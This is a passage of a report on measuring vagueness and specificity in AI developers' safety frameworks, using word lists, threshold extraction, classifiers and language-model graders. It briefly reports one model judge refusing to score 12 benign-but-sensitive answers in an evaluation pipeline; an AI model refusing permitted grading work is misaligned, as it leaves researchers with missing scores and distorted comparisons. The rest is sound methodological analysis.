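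The same design would suit safety frameworks, at least for measuring specificity. Experts would need to judge whether a threshold is low enough, but most careful readers could say whether a framework gives a number for it, names the person who must act, or sets a deadline. If two people answered these questions separately for every framework, their disagreements would also help locate ambiguous sentences.

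## Counting hedging terms and standard wording

The simplest kind of text analysis counts words. A researcher supplies a list of hedging terms, and a program counts how often they appear in the document and divides the total by the document's length or some other figure. The only judgement involved is in choosing the list and the divisor, and most errors come from those choices.

### From a document to a score

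The researcher first removes anything that isn't the company's own running text, such as tables, page headers and standard forms. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) counted words in American companies' annual reports but left out the attachments. This was partly because most of the later reports came with a standard certificate from the chief executive that contains the words "untrue", "omit" and "fraud", and counting those words would have made honest companies look worse.

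Next, the program splits the text into sentences so the researcher can keep the commitments and drop the background. It then compares each word or phrase with the list. The list has to include the different forms of a word. Loughran and McDonald wrote these out individually because an automatic rule can change the meaning ("odds" is not the plural of "odd").

Here is an invented passage of 60 words:

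*We will test every new model for cyber risk before release. We aim to repeat the tests every six months, and we may add outside testers where appropriate. Criminals may learn to avoid our filters. If a model reaches our High level, we must finish a safety review before any public release. We last revised this policy in May 2026.*

Suppose the list of hedging terms contains "may", "aim to" and "where appropriate". A program that ignores capital letters finds five matches, including the month. The simplest score divides them by the number of words:

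5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3%

The hedging share compares the hedging terms with firm verbs, here "will" and "must":

hedging share = hedging terms ÷ (hedging terms + firm verbs) = 5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71%

Two of the five matches are mistakes. One is the date, and the other describes what criminals might do. Without them, the hedging share is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

The choice of divisor matters when a company adds text. If it added 60 words about its history, with no hedging terms or firm verbs, the first score would halve to 4.2%, while the hedging share would stay at 71%. The hedging share is therefore the better measure for documents of different lengths, but sentences with firm verbs can still lower it. Adding three like "We will publish this policy in English" would reduce it to 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

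Deleting the passage's second sentence, which contains three of the hedging terms, would also lower the share to 50%. The framework would then look firmer even though the company had dropped its only promise to repeat the tests.

### Word lists for company filings

The best-known word lists come from finance. Researchers there had been using a list of negative words from a Harvard dictionary made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald tried it on 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-quarters of the matches were words like "tax", "cost" and "liability", which aren't normally bad news in a financial report. In one mining company's report, "mine" accounted for more than a quarter of the words counted as negative.

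So they made their own lists. They went through the words that appeared in at least 5 percent of the reports and judged how companies most likely used each one. Three of the resulting lists are relevant to hedging:

| List | Number of words | Examples | Average share of a report's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, depend, fluctuate | 1.20% |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, depending, might, possibly | 0.43% |
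| Strong modal | 19 | always, highest, must, will | 0.26% |

If weak modal words count as hedging terms and strong ones as firm verbs, a report with these average proportions has a hedging share of 0.43 ÷ 0.69, or about 62%. This is a rough baseline for documents that companies write for regulators and investors.

Loughran and McDonald tested their lists against share prices, trading volume and later accounting problems, and found significant relationships. The lists evidently measure something that matters to investors. But the tests don't show that an outsider could check the promises of a company that uses few weak modal words.

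The lists are still in use, and the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* makes them free for academic research. The dictionary consists of single words, so a program that relies on it alone would miss "as appropriate" and "aim to". The total word count, used as the divisor, can also be too low. The university's *10X Summaries*, which gives word counts for each filing, counts only words that are in the dictionary. The dictionary has few abbreviations, so the same method would make a safety framework full of terms like KRI and KCI seem shorter than it is, and slightly more hedged.

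Word lists also become outdated. According to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Loughran and McDonald's negative words have become less negative over time in annual reports. One possible reason is that companies adapt to the list. Loughran and McDonald expected this and tried to make it harder by including many words.

### Vagueness in privacy policies

Website privacy policies resemble safety frameworks more closely than annual reports do, because in them a company tells outsiders how it will behave. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) drew up a list of vague terms from 15 such policies. The same four researchers used it to compare companies in Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*. They sorted the terms into four categories:

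| Category | What it leaves unclear | Examples | Share of vague terms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | What triggers the action | as needed, as appropriate, from time to time | 7.2% |
| Generalisation | How far the statement applies | generally, typically, mostly | 3.6% |
| Modality | Whether the action happens at all | may, might, could, possibly | 70.6% |
| Numeric quantifier | How much or how many | some, certain, most, various | 18.6% |

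One sentence can contain all four kinds of vague term. Reidenberg and colleagues adapted an example from the home-improvement chain Lowe's about sharing customers' data with service providers. It has six vague terms: "generally", "certain", "some", "as necessary" and two uses of "may". They read the sentence as letting the company share the data with any service provider for any purpose.

The researchers expected that a statement would become vaguer with each term added to it. To find out, they showed people pairs of statements and asked which was clearer. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning many such choices into a score for each item. If two statements have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a reader finds the first one vaguer is:

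P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

These are some of the scores:

| Terms in the statement | Vagueness score |
|---|---|
| Generalisation + modality ("may generally") | 4.05 |
| Generalisation | 3.55 |
| All four categories | 2.90 |
| Modality ("may") | 2.87 |
| Numeric quantifier ("some") | 2.71 |
| Condition + modality ("may … as needed") | 1.86 |
| Condition ("as needed") | 1.78 |

Adding a generalisation to "may" made a statement vaguer, but, contrary to expectation, adding a condition made it clearer. By the formula, a reader would pick "may generally" as vaguer than "may … as needed" about 90 percent of the time. A statement with all four kinds of term scored almost the same as one with "may" alone, although a simple count would make it four times as vague. Readers also found "might", "could" and "possibly" progressively vaguer than "may", and "as appropriate" vaguer than "as necessary".

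These scores measure how clear a statement seems to a reader, not how specific it is. "We may pause deployment as necessary" would probably seem clearer than "We may pause deployment", because "as necessary" suggests that the company pauses only when it has a reason. But the phrase gives an outsider nothing to check, because the company decides what is necessary.

In another part of their study, however, Bhatia and colleagues presented people with imagined situations and found that they became less willing to share personal information as the policy became vaguer.

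### From vague terms to a policy's score

Reidenberg and colleagues scored only the statements in a policy that said a company collects, keeps, shares or uses a particular type of information. A statement with no vague terms scored 0, and any other took its score from the reader survey. The policy's score was the average over these statements rather than a count of its vague terms.

Suppose a policy contains ten statements. Six are clear, two contain only "may", one contains "may generally" and one "may … as needed". Its score is:

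(2 × 2.87 + 4.05 + 1.86) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.16

The scores differ a lot from a plain count of vague terms. Verizon's policy had 135 vague terms and Overstock's had 24, but Overstock's scored as vaguer, at 1.71 against 1.38, because it had far fewer clear statements. AT&T and Time Warner had similar counts, 70 and 85, but Time Warner scored 2.09, about double AT&T's 1.04. Reidenberg and colleagues take a doubled score to mean that a policy is twice as vague. That claims too much, because the survey scores are on a logarithmic scale, where differences, but not ratios, have a clear meaning. The scores are safer for ranking policies than for measuring how far apart they are.

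The main purpose of the study was to see whether regulation makes policies clearer. It compared three groups:

| Group | Policies | What the rules provided | Average vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks using a federal model form | 5 | Wording approved by eight agencies | 0.52 |
| Members of the US-EU Safe Harbor agreement | 5 | A list of subjects to cover | 1.20 |
| Companies with no specific duty to give notice | 10 | Nothing | 1.36 |

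The last average seems to be a mistake, because the ten scores printed in the study average 1.47. The order of the groups is the same either way. Reidenberg and colleagues conclude that supplying model language makes policies clearer and that listing required subjects has much less effect.

Regulators had written and tested much of the text in the banks' policies, which explains their striking result. The comparison between the other two groups is weaker. Four of the five Safe Harbor policies came from job sites, whereas most of the unregulated companies were shops or telecoms firms, so the difference may come from the industry. The fifth Safe Harbor member, the bookseller Barnes & Noble, had a vaguer policy than any of the unregulated shops. Reidenberg and colleagues warn that the samples are too small for broad generalisations.

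California's SB 53 is closer to the Safe Harbor approach than to the model form, since it lists subjects to cover and leaves the wording to developers. If safety frameworks followed the same pattern as privacy policies, the law would make them more complete but not much clearer, though 20 privacy policies are weak evidence for that.

Omissions were a problem here as well. The policies of Citigroup and PNC didn't mention how long the banks keep customers' data, yet PNC's policy had the lowest vagueness score of all 20. Reidenberg and colleagues therefore report separately how many of the four subjects a policy leaves out.

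The later study *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals* (Bhatia and Breaux, 2018) looked for missing information in 202 individual statements from five shops' policies. It marked which questions each statement answered, such as who acts, on what data, why and under what condition. The statements described 19 cases of a company keeping data, and only one of these included a length of time. A statement like "We keep your purchase history" has no hedging term, so a word count would rate it perfectly clear. People also perceived less risk when a statement gave a condition and a purpose.

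### Names, numbers and repeated phrases

Some measures need no list of hedging terms. One counts named entities (people, organisations, places, dates, percentages and sums of money) and divides the total by the number of words, which gives a rough measure of how much concrete detail a text contains. Software can recognise named entities fairly well. Hope, Hu and Lu applied this measure to company disclosures in 2016.

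The specific promise about virology tests that opens this subject's first example, with its 60 percent threshold and 14-day deadline, has two such entities in 48 words, or 4.2%. The vague version has none, so the measure correctly ranks the specific version higher. But the sentence "At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework" has two entities in 15 words, or 13%, and doesn't commit its writer to anything. A framework with a long history section would therefore score well. The measure also gives no credit for "the chief safety officer" because it isn't a name, even though an outsider could tell from it exactly who has to act.

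Other measures count repeated text. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, four words and checks how many also appear elsewhere. Runs that appear in other companies' documents are probably standard wording, while those that appear in the same company's previous version show which passages it left unchanged. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied repeated wording in company filings, and *Lazy Prices*, by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, compares successive filings.

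Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will update the safety case after each major release", and a new version changes "will" to "may". The sentence contains seven runs of four words, and five are unchanged, so 71 percent of it is repeated. In a framework of 10,000 words, the same edit would alter only four runs, and the repeated share would be 99.96 percent. The total is therefore a poor indicator of whether an edit matters. The program is more useful for finding altered sentences for a person to read.

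Standard wording can also be precise. The banks' model form was standard wording and had the clearest text in the privacy study. If every developer used SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm, as Anthropic does in its compliance framework, the share of repeated text would rise, but the definitions would be no less exact.

Some of the revisions that Zhu and SaferAI found by reading the frameworks show how differently the measures behave:

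| Revision | Hedging terms | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: a safety case "will be updated" becomes "may be updated if deemed necessary" | More | No change |
| xAI: notifying law enforcement "immediately" becomes "we may notify" | More | No change |
| Google DeepMind: three named councils become an "appropriate governance function" | More, if the list includes "appropriate" | Fewer |
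| Google DeepMind: twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress becomes "historical rates" | No change | Fewer |
| xAI: a limit of 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark becomes general language about acceptable risk | Probably no change | Fewer |

Neither column captures all five, so a researcher would want both. A comparison of repeated text would flag all of these passages as new but wouldn't show whether the promise had become stronger or weaker.

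### Errors in safety frameworks

"May" causes the most trouble because it is common and has many uses. In "Any employee may take a concern to the board", it gives staff a right. In "No one may release a model without the board's approval", it is part of a strict ban. Loughran and McDonald checked for negation only with positive words, by searching the three preceding words for "no", "not", "never" and a few others. Applied to "may", that rule would detect the ban but miss "Staff may not release a model", where the negative comes after "may".

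Dates are easier to fix, but leaving them in can badly distort the count. If a 25-page policy had "May 2025" at the foot of every page and nobody removed it, the program would count "May" as a hedging term 25 times.

The privacy researchers' list of vague terms includes "can", but AI developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon. A program using the list would therefore count "can" as vague in the sentences that specify when safeguards apply. This is the same kind of mistake as counting "liability" as bad news in an annual report. Reidenberg and colleagues say that anyone applying their method to another type of document should update the terms first, and they think reviewing a handful of documents would be enough to do this. The reader survey would also need repeating, because people may judge promises about dangerous AI differently from promises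 about their shopping data.

Honest scientific uncertainty is harder to separate from evasion. In this invented sentence, a developer admits a weakness in its test and responds with a firm, exact promise: "Our test could miss some abilities, so we will apply the safeguards at 40 percent instead of 60." A program would count "could" and "some" as hedging terms and "will" as a firm verb, giving a hedging share of 67%. The developer would get a better score if it left out the admission, even though readers would learn less.

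A researcher can avoid some of these errors by counting hedging terms only in commitments, selected the way Zhu did. That would exclude most descriptions of criminals, test results and model abilities. It wouldn't help with the invented sentence about the test, which contains both the admission and the promise. Selecting commitments also requires understanding grammar and context, so the method is no longer a simple word count and becomes more like extracting conditions and thresholds.

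Another common remedy comes from search engines. It gives less weight to words that appear in many documents, by multiplying a word's count (after damping it) by:

log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

Loughran and McDonald found that giving less weight to words that appear in more documents largely corrected the errors caused by the Harvard list, because it reduced the influence of common but irrelevant words. With a dozen safety frameworks, the same weighting could remove a relevant word. If all twelve contain "may", its weight is log(12 ÷ 12), which is zero, so the most common hedging term adds nothing to the score.

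The most serious problem is the small number of frameworks. In a study of 50,000 reports, misclassified words mostly add noise, and a real pattern can still be detected. Loughran and McDonald's correlation between negative words and share returns was only −0.021. Distinguishing a correlation that small from chance at the usual 5 percent level would require roughly 8,700 independent reports.

Now suppose a researcher wanted to know whether developers with lower hedging shares get better marks from SaferAI. With twelve frameworks, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to pass the same test. A researcher who tried ten unrelated measures would also have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that passed by luck:

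1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Following one developer over time doesn't solve this, because most have published only a few versions, and different edits can change the hedging share by the same amount. For example, a framework with 40 hedging terms and 60 firm verbs has a hedging share of 40%. The share would rise to about 45% if the developer changed "will" to "may" in five promises, or if it left every promise alone and added an appendix on the limits of its tests with ten more uses of "may". Telling these apart requires reading the new version.

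## Extracting thresholds and conditional commitments

To tell whether a developer has weakened a promise or only lengthened an appendix, a researcher has to record, for each commitment, both what would trigger it and what the developer would then do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) attributes the template for such commitments to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued that people could prepare this way without agreeing on whether the danger was imminent.

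### From a document to a table

Extraction turns a framework into a table with one row per commitment. It takes four steps:

1. Pick out the commitments. Zhu's test, that the developer is the subject and the verb ties it to a practice, yielded between 17 and 73 commitments in each earlier version that Zhu compared with its successor.
2. For each commitment, copy out the words that give the trigger, test, threshold, action, deadline, actor and checker. Leave a field blank if the document has nothing for it.
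3. Search the rest of the document for definitions and exceptions that affect the same commitment.
4. Divide the number of filled fields by the number that apply.

The search for exceptions is easy to skip, but it is often the most important step. Zhu found an exception in a footnote to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, under which a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A program that read one sentence at a time would record OpenAI's main rules and miss the footnote. OpenAI also did not include it in its own list of changes.

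### A rule from Meta's framework

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from 2026, contains a rule about models that reach its "high" level of risk. If tests run before any safeguards are in place suggest that a model has reached that level, Meta won't deploy it externally without strong further evidence. The evidence has to show that the safeguards would withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The fields look like this:

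| Field | Meta's wording | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a model "has crossed the high risk threshold" | Yes |
| Test | "pre-mitigation testing" | Partly: a stage of testing, but no named test |
| Threshold | "high" | No figure in the sentence |
| Action | "will not deploy the model externally" | Yes |
| Deadline | none | Not needed, since the ban applies at once |
| Actor | "we" | Partly: the company, but no person or body |
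| Checker | none | No |

Of the six fields that apply, a strict coder would count two as filled (33 percent), and a lenient coder who accepted the partial answers would count four (67 percent). Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat partial answers before they start, and should ideally publish both figures.

The seven fields also miss the most important change in this rule, the addition of an exception. In version 1.1, Meta said it would not release a high-risk model externally, and the sentence included no exception. Meta can now deploy such a model if it finds the evidence for its safeguards strong enough. The score would hardly change, because the trigger and the action are nearly the same in both versions. An eighth field, for exceptions, would record the difference.

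### Why a digit is not a threshold

Searching for digits is the quickest way to look for quantified thresholds, but most digits in a framework belong to dates, section numbers, version numbers and names such as ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The search also misses numbers written as words, as in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

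Examples cause subtler errors. Zhu treats whatever follows "for example", "e.g." or "such as" as an illustration, so a developer can drop it without changing the rule. But when a list follows "including", the rule covers every item on it.

Google DeepMind's old threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The "2x" was only an example, so the company could have decided that 1.5 times or 3 times was substantial. The years were binding because they fixed the baseline, so when the company replaced them with "historical rates", it changed the threshold itself. A search for digits would show that both the "2x" and the years had been removed, but not that only the years had been part of the rule.

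### Two measures of completeness

Two simple measures summarise the table. The first is the share of thresholds that have a number, a unit and a test:

threshold completeness = thresholds with all three ÷ all thresholds

Here are five thresholds from different developers, some of them since replaced:

| Threshold | Digits? | Number, unit and test? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025: dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Yes | Yes |
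| Anthropic, version 2.2: roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | Yes | No test |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0: "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress | Yes | No binding number |
| OpenAI: "meaningful" help for novices compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes, a date | No number |
| Meta, version 2: "high" risk | No | No number |

A digit search would pick out four of the five, or 80 percent. Threshold completeness is one in five, or 20 percent.

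The other measure covers conditional commitments:

condition completeness = conditional commitments whose trigger and action are both observable ÷ all conditional commitments

A trigger or an action is observable if two outsiders who saw the same records would agree on whether it had happened. The checker field separately covers whether the developer lets anyone see the records.

Meta's rule fails because of its trigger. Outsiders could agree on whether Meta had deployed a model but not on whether its risk was "high". The example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fails in both its trigger and its promised response. A developer would add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders could establish whether monitoring existed but could argue indefinitely about "meaningfully"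 and "enhanced".

One of Anthropic's old rules came much closer to passing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold. Version 3 replaced this trigger with a schedule of risk reports. Zhu notes that Anthropic's announcement gives the new schedule but doesn't say that the fourfold trigger was removed. Replacing the trigger would lower condition completeness, even though a calendar deadline is at least as easy to check as a compute trigger. Unconditional promises with a date therefore need a separate count.

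Neither measure shows how demanding a promise is. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. The newer promise is weaker but just as specific.

The denominators are small, too, so the results depend on how the researcher divides the text. Suppose only one of a framework's four thresholds is complete, which gives 25 percent. If that threshold covers biology, hacking and loss of control, another researcher might count it as three and get three out of six, or 50 percent. Zhu had the same problem when measuring the share of changes that developers had failed to identify fully in their own accounts of a revision. The share was 64 percent when Zhu counted individual commitments and 49 percent when Zhu grouped them by section.

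A framework with a single threshold could also score 100 percent if that threshold were complete. Researchers should publish the counts beside the shares so readers can see whether a high percentage comes from twenty complete thresholds or one.

### Trained classifiers

Filling in these tables by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to teach programs to recognise vague language from examples. For *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, Lebanoff and Liu (2018) took about 4,500 sentences from 100 website policies. Five paid online workers read each sentence, marked its vague terms and scored it from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). A word counted as vague if at least two workers marked it.

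They then trained two programs to find the vague words. One looked at each word alone, much like a word list that a computer had learned for itself, while the other also took account of the surrounding words:

| Program | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 11.3% | 78.2% | 19.7% |
| Word in context | 68.4% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged words that the workers also judged vague. Recall is the share of vague words that the program found, and the F-score combines the two. Almost nine in ten of the words the first program flagged were false alarms. Context made the program far more accurate, but it still missed nearly half the vague words. About half of the missed words were nouns, such as "efforts" and "services", which may be vague because policies don't define them. Safety frameworks use many similar nouns, including "safeguards" and "mitigations".

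Whole sentences were harder to classify. Lebanoff and Liu sorted them into four levels, from clear to extremely vague, and their best program reached an F-score of 52 percent. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 34 percent. The program did worst on vague sentences, which matter most here. Of the 1,005 sentences the workers had rated vague or extremely vague, it put only 73, or 7 percent, in either category. It labelled nearly all the rest "somewhat clear", the correct label for half the sentences in the collection.

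At least three of the five workers gave the same vagueness score for only 47 percent of the sentences, so the program learned from noisy labels. Lebanoff and Liu also kept only sentences with at least one of 40 cue words for vagueness, so their results don't show whether a program could recognise a sentence like OpenAI's rule about leadership's final decisions, which has no hedging term.

These programs date from 2018, and newer language models understand context much better. The shortage of examples is harder to overcome. The collection had only 81 extremely vague sentences, and there are far fewer safety frameworks than privacy policies.

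### Cheap talk about the climate

Companies publish many more climate reports than safety frameworks, which makes climate promises a better subject for trained classifiers. Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke used ClimateBERT, a language model that researchers had trained further on texts about the climate. One classifier found passages in which a company made a climate commitment, and another judged whether the passage was specific. Their cheap-talk index is:

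cheap-talk index = commitments that are not specific ÷ all commitments

In a study of annual reports from large listed companies, cheap talk, or vague promises, was more common among firms that had backed voluntary standards for climate disclosure and less common among firms that investors had singled out for pressure on climate policy. Cheap talk also went with more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, so they don't show that vague promises cause emissions or that investor pressure makes promises clearer. But they connect the wording to something outside the document, which agreement between coders can't do. A similar test for safety frameworks would be to check whether developers with vaguer commitments later break more of them.

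The index counts only commitments because a text can be specific without committing to anything. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used language models to analyse companies' climate texts, found that 86.5 percent of firms made explicit climate commitments and 77.6 percent gave specific disclosures. Of the firms without a commitment, 43 percent still gave specific information about things they had done. A specificity classifier run on a whole safety framework would likewise raise a developer's score for a detailed account of last year's tests.

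Classification errors also make differences look smaller. Suppose a program recognises 60 percent of vague commitments and wrongly labels 10 percent of specific ones as vague. If 40 percent of a framework's commitments are really vague, the program will report:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 30%

If a revision raises the true share to 60 percent, the program will report:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 40%

A rise of 20 points would look like a rise of 10. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but they have to measure those rates on safety frameworks, because a program may make different mistakes on other documents.

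### Asking a language model to grade

A general-purpose language model needs no training set. The researcher puts the grading rules and the document into the prompt and asks for a score. A sensible procedure also requires the model to quote the passage behind each score and give its reason. An ordinary program can then check that the quotation appears in the document.

The researcher runs the model several times to see whether its scores change, and compares those scores with ones given by people who haven't seen the model's answers. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, advises researchers to report the model's version, the date of access, the sampling settings (which control how much its answers vary), the final prompt and how they turned its output into scores. Without these details, readers couldn't tell whether a developer's score had changed because of a new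 framework or a new grader.

Zhu's study is the closest to this procedure for safety frameworks. A Claude model from Anthropic went through 710 rows, each containing a commitment from the old version, the new version or both, and recorded the text, a reason for each code and its confidence. All 2,130 quoted fields were checked against the documents. As Zhu points out, this check shows only that the quotations are accurate. A model can still misjudge whether a quoted sentence has become weaker.

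Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. In the final coding, 230 of the 306 traced changes (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Developers' triggers and thresholds changed in substance 69 times, and Zhu notes that these revisions repeatedly removed a number.

Three fresh runs of the same model agreed closely with one another but much less with Zhu on whether a developer's own account had announced a change (alpha of about 0.70). The runs used the code for "partially announced" far more often than Zhu did. Zhu then re-examined the disputed rows and changed 125 announcement codes, which raised alpha to about 0.85. Much of that rise was inevitable because Zhu had revised the rows in dispute.

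The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell only from 77 to 75 percent, but the share that developers hadn't mentioned at all fell from 53 to 30 percent. A finding that depends on an unclear boundary between two codes can change a lot on a second reading, even when every quotation is correct.

### Comparisons with people

Other studies have compared models with human graders, though on different kinds of document. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and steered about two-thirds of them towards a violation. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act.

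The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. Its weighted kappa, another measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.86. The experts agreed less with one another, with an alpha of 0.65, but that doesn't mean the model is better than a lawyer, because the median smooths out individual experts' quirks and this version of kappa penalises small misses lightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, a miss of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a miss of four.

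Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54 percent of the extracts above the experts' median and only 2 percent below it. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. The extracts may also have been easier than real documents, because each concerned a single article and many had a violation written in on purpose. The test covered the Act's rules for high-risk systems, not the Code of Practice under which developers submit frameworks.

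*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system for the Code that grades AI models' answers to test questions, not companies' documents. Its two model judges agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. Safety frameworks discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model grading them could also refuse. The grading program should record refusals as missing scores, because a zero would make the developer look worse.

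Results for policy documents have been less encouraging. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used a language model to compare AI safety documents topic by topic on a five-point scale. The human graders largely agreed with one another, but the model's scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. The study recommends using the system to draft summaries and point out possible differences for a person to check.

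For Stanford's transparency index, Wan and colleagues had a program built on Claude 4 search for evidence alongside the human team on six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the program found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed something the team had found on 8. It did well on facts scattered across many pages and worse where a few documents needed close reading, which suggests leaving the close reading to people. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, and it often took an expert to spot them. A safety framework is a single document that needs close reading, so it is the kind of material the program handled less well.

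The same study gives an idea of how well people do. Two scorers independently answered 1,300 yes-or-no questions and agreed on 89.4 percent. Companies' scores averaged about 31 out of 100 before they had a chance to respond, so two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would have disagreed about 43 percent of the time. That gives an alpha of roughly:

1 − (0.106 ÷ 0.43) ≈ 0.75

A model that reached about 0.75 against people on a similar checklist would therefore be doing about as well as a second trained scorer.

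### Three models can make the same mistake

Having several models vote can make automated grades steadier. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three models grade the public documentation of AI models, labeling each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80 percent, while Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100 the same month. The two studies used different questions and covered different xAI models, so both figures could be defensible, but a gap that wide is a reason to check the votes against human graders before relying on them.

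Voting helps only if the graders make different mistakes. If each of three graders is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

If the models all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that leading models tended to share errors when marking student essays. They also bunched their marks towards the middle and gave more weight than people did to surface features of the writing. If models bunched their marks for safety frameworks in the same way, they would hide differences between developers and give higher marks in the many places where SaferAI gives very low ones.

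A grader's attention to surface features is a particular problem when a document uses polished language to say little. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features could sway models judging the safety of other models' answers, and that these judges agreed with people only 62 to 71 percent of the time. The study of student essays concludes that institutions should validate a grader on their own material, and again whenever the model changes. Validating a grader on frameworks requires a set of human marks for comparison.

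### SaferAI's marks as a test set

SaferAI has published such a set, containing the 780 marks that Stelling and colleagues gave, with quotations and more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. A researcher could give a model one framework and one checklist, ask for a mark and a quotation, and compare both with the published ones. Comparing the quotations helps to explain a wrong mark, because it shows whether the model misread the framework and picked the wrong passage, or picked the right passage and misapplied the checklist.

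On some criteria nearly every developer got 0% or 10%, so a model that always gave one of those marks would seem to do quite well in the comparison. A measure that allows for chance agreement would correct for this. The 780 marks also come from only twelve documents. If a researcher uses some of the marks to adjust the prompt, the final test should use marks from other developers.

SaferAI's marks also shouldn't be treated as an answer key. Without an agreement statistic for SaferAI's graders, nobody knows how closely a good model should match them. Some of the marks look wrong, such as Meta's 0% for quantitative thresholds. A model that gave Meta some credit there would lose points for what looks like a correct reading of the framework. When a model and SaferAI disagree, someone who doesn't know which of them gave each mark should decide.

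The hardest problem is that the answers are public. The study has been online since December 2025, and an earlier set of marks since July of that year. If a model was trained on web pages collected since then, its training data may include both the frameworks and their marks, and it could reproduce Anthropic's 25% from memory without assessing the framework. A good result would then be weak evidence of how the model would grade a new framework.

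A researcher can check for this by asking the model for the marks without giving it the frameworks, since it shouldn't be able to do better than an informed guess. Another way is to edit the frameworks. If "will" becomes "may" in a key promise, or a threshold loses its number, the model should lower the relevant mark, while a model working from memory might leave it unchanged. Removing the company's name also helps, though a distinctive phrase like "Responsible Scaling Policy" would still identify Anthropic.

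The safest test would use frameworks that appeared after the model's training ended. Several developers have revised theirs in 2026, so there is plenty of new text. At least two people would have to mark the new versions separately and keep their marks private until the model had finished. How closely their marks agreed would also show how reliable SaferAI's criteria are.

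## Whether the tools detect vagueness chosen for legal safety

Developers' past revisions to their safety documents are a good test of these tools because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Lawyers may have asked for some of the changes to avoid commitments that the company could later break.

### Why counsel may prefer loose wording

American courts often dismiss lawsuits over general corporate optimism, which they call puffery, on the ground that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued the company after its chief executive resigned over breaches of its ethics code. They argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court ruled against them, saying that such a code states a company's hopes and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it.

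A precise statement carries more legal risk than a vague one like "safety comes first" because it can be checked against records and found wrong. In *In re Massey Energy* (2012), investors sued a coal company after an explosion killed 29 miners. The statements the investors called false included published injury rates, and a federal judge let the case go ahead.

Those cases concerned what investors had relied on. California's SB 53 creates a more direct risk. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and must not make a materially false or misleading statement about that compliance or about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are in section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't excuse a breach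 of the framework on those grounds. If the framework sets a 14-day deadline, a developer that sincerely tries to meet it but takes 20 days has still breached the framework.

Vague wording gives only partial legal protection. SB 53 covers both false and misleading statements, and California's suit against OpenAI cites broad assurances of control as well as exact promises.

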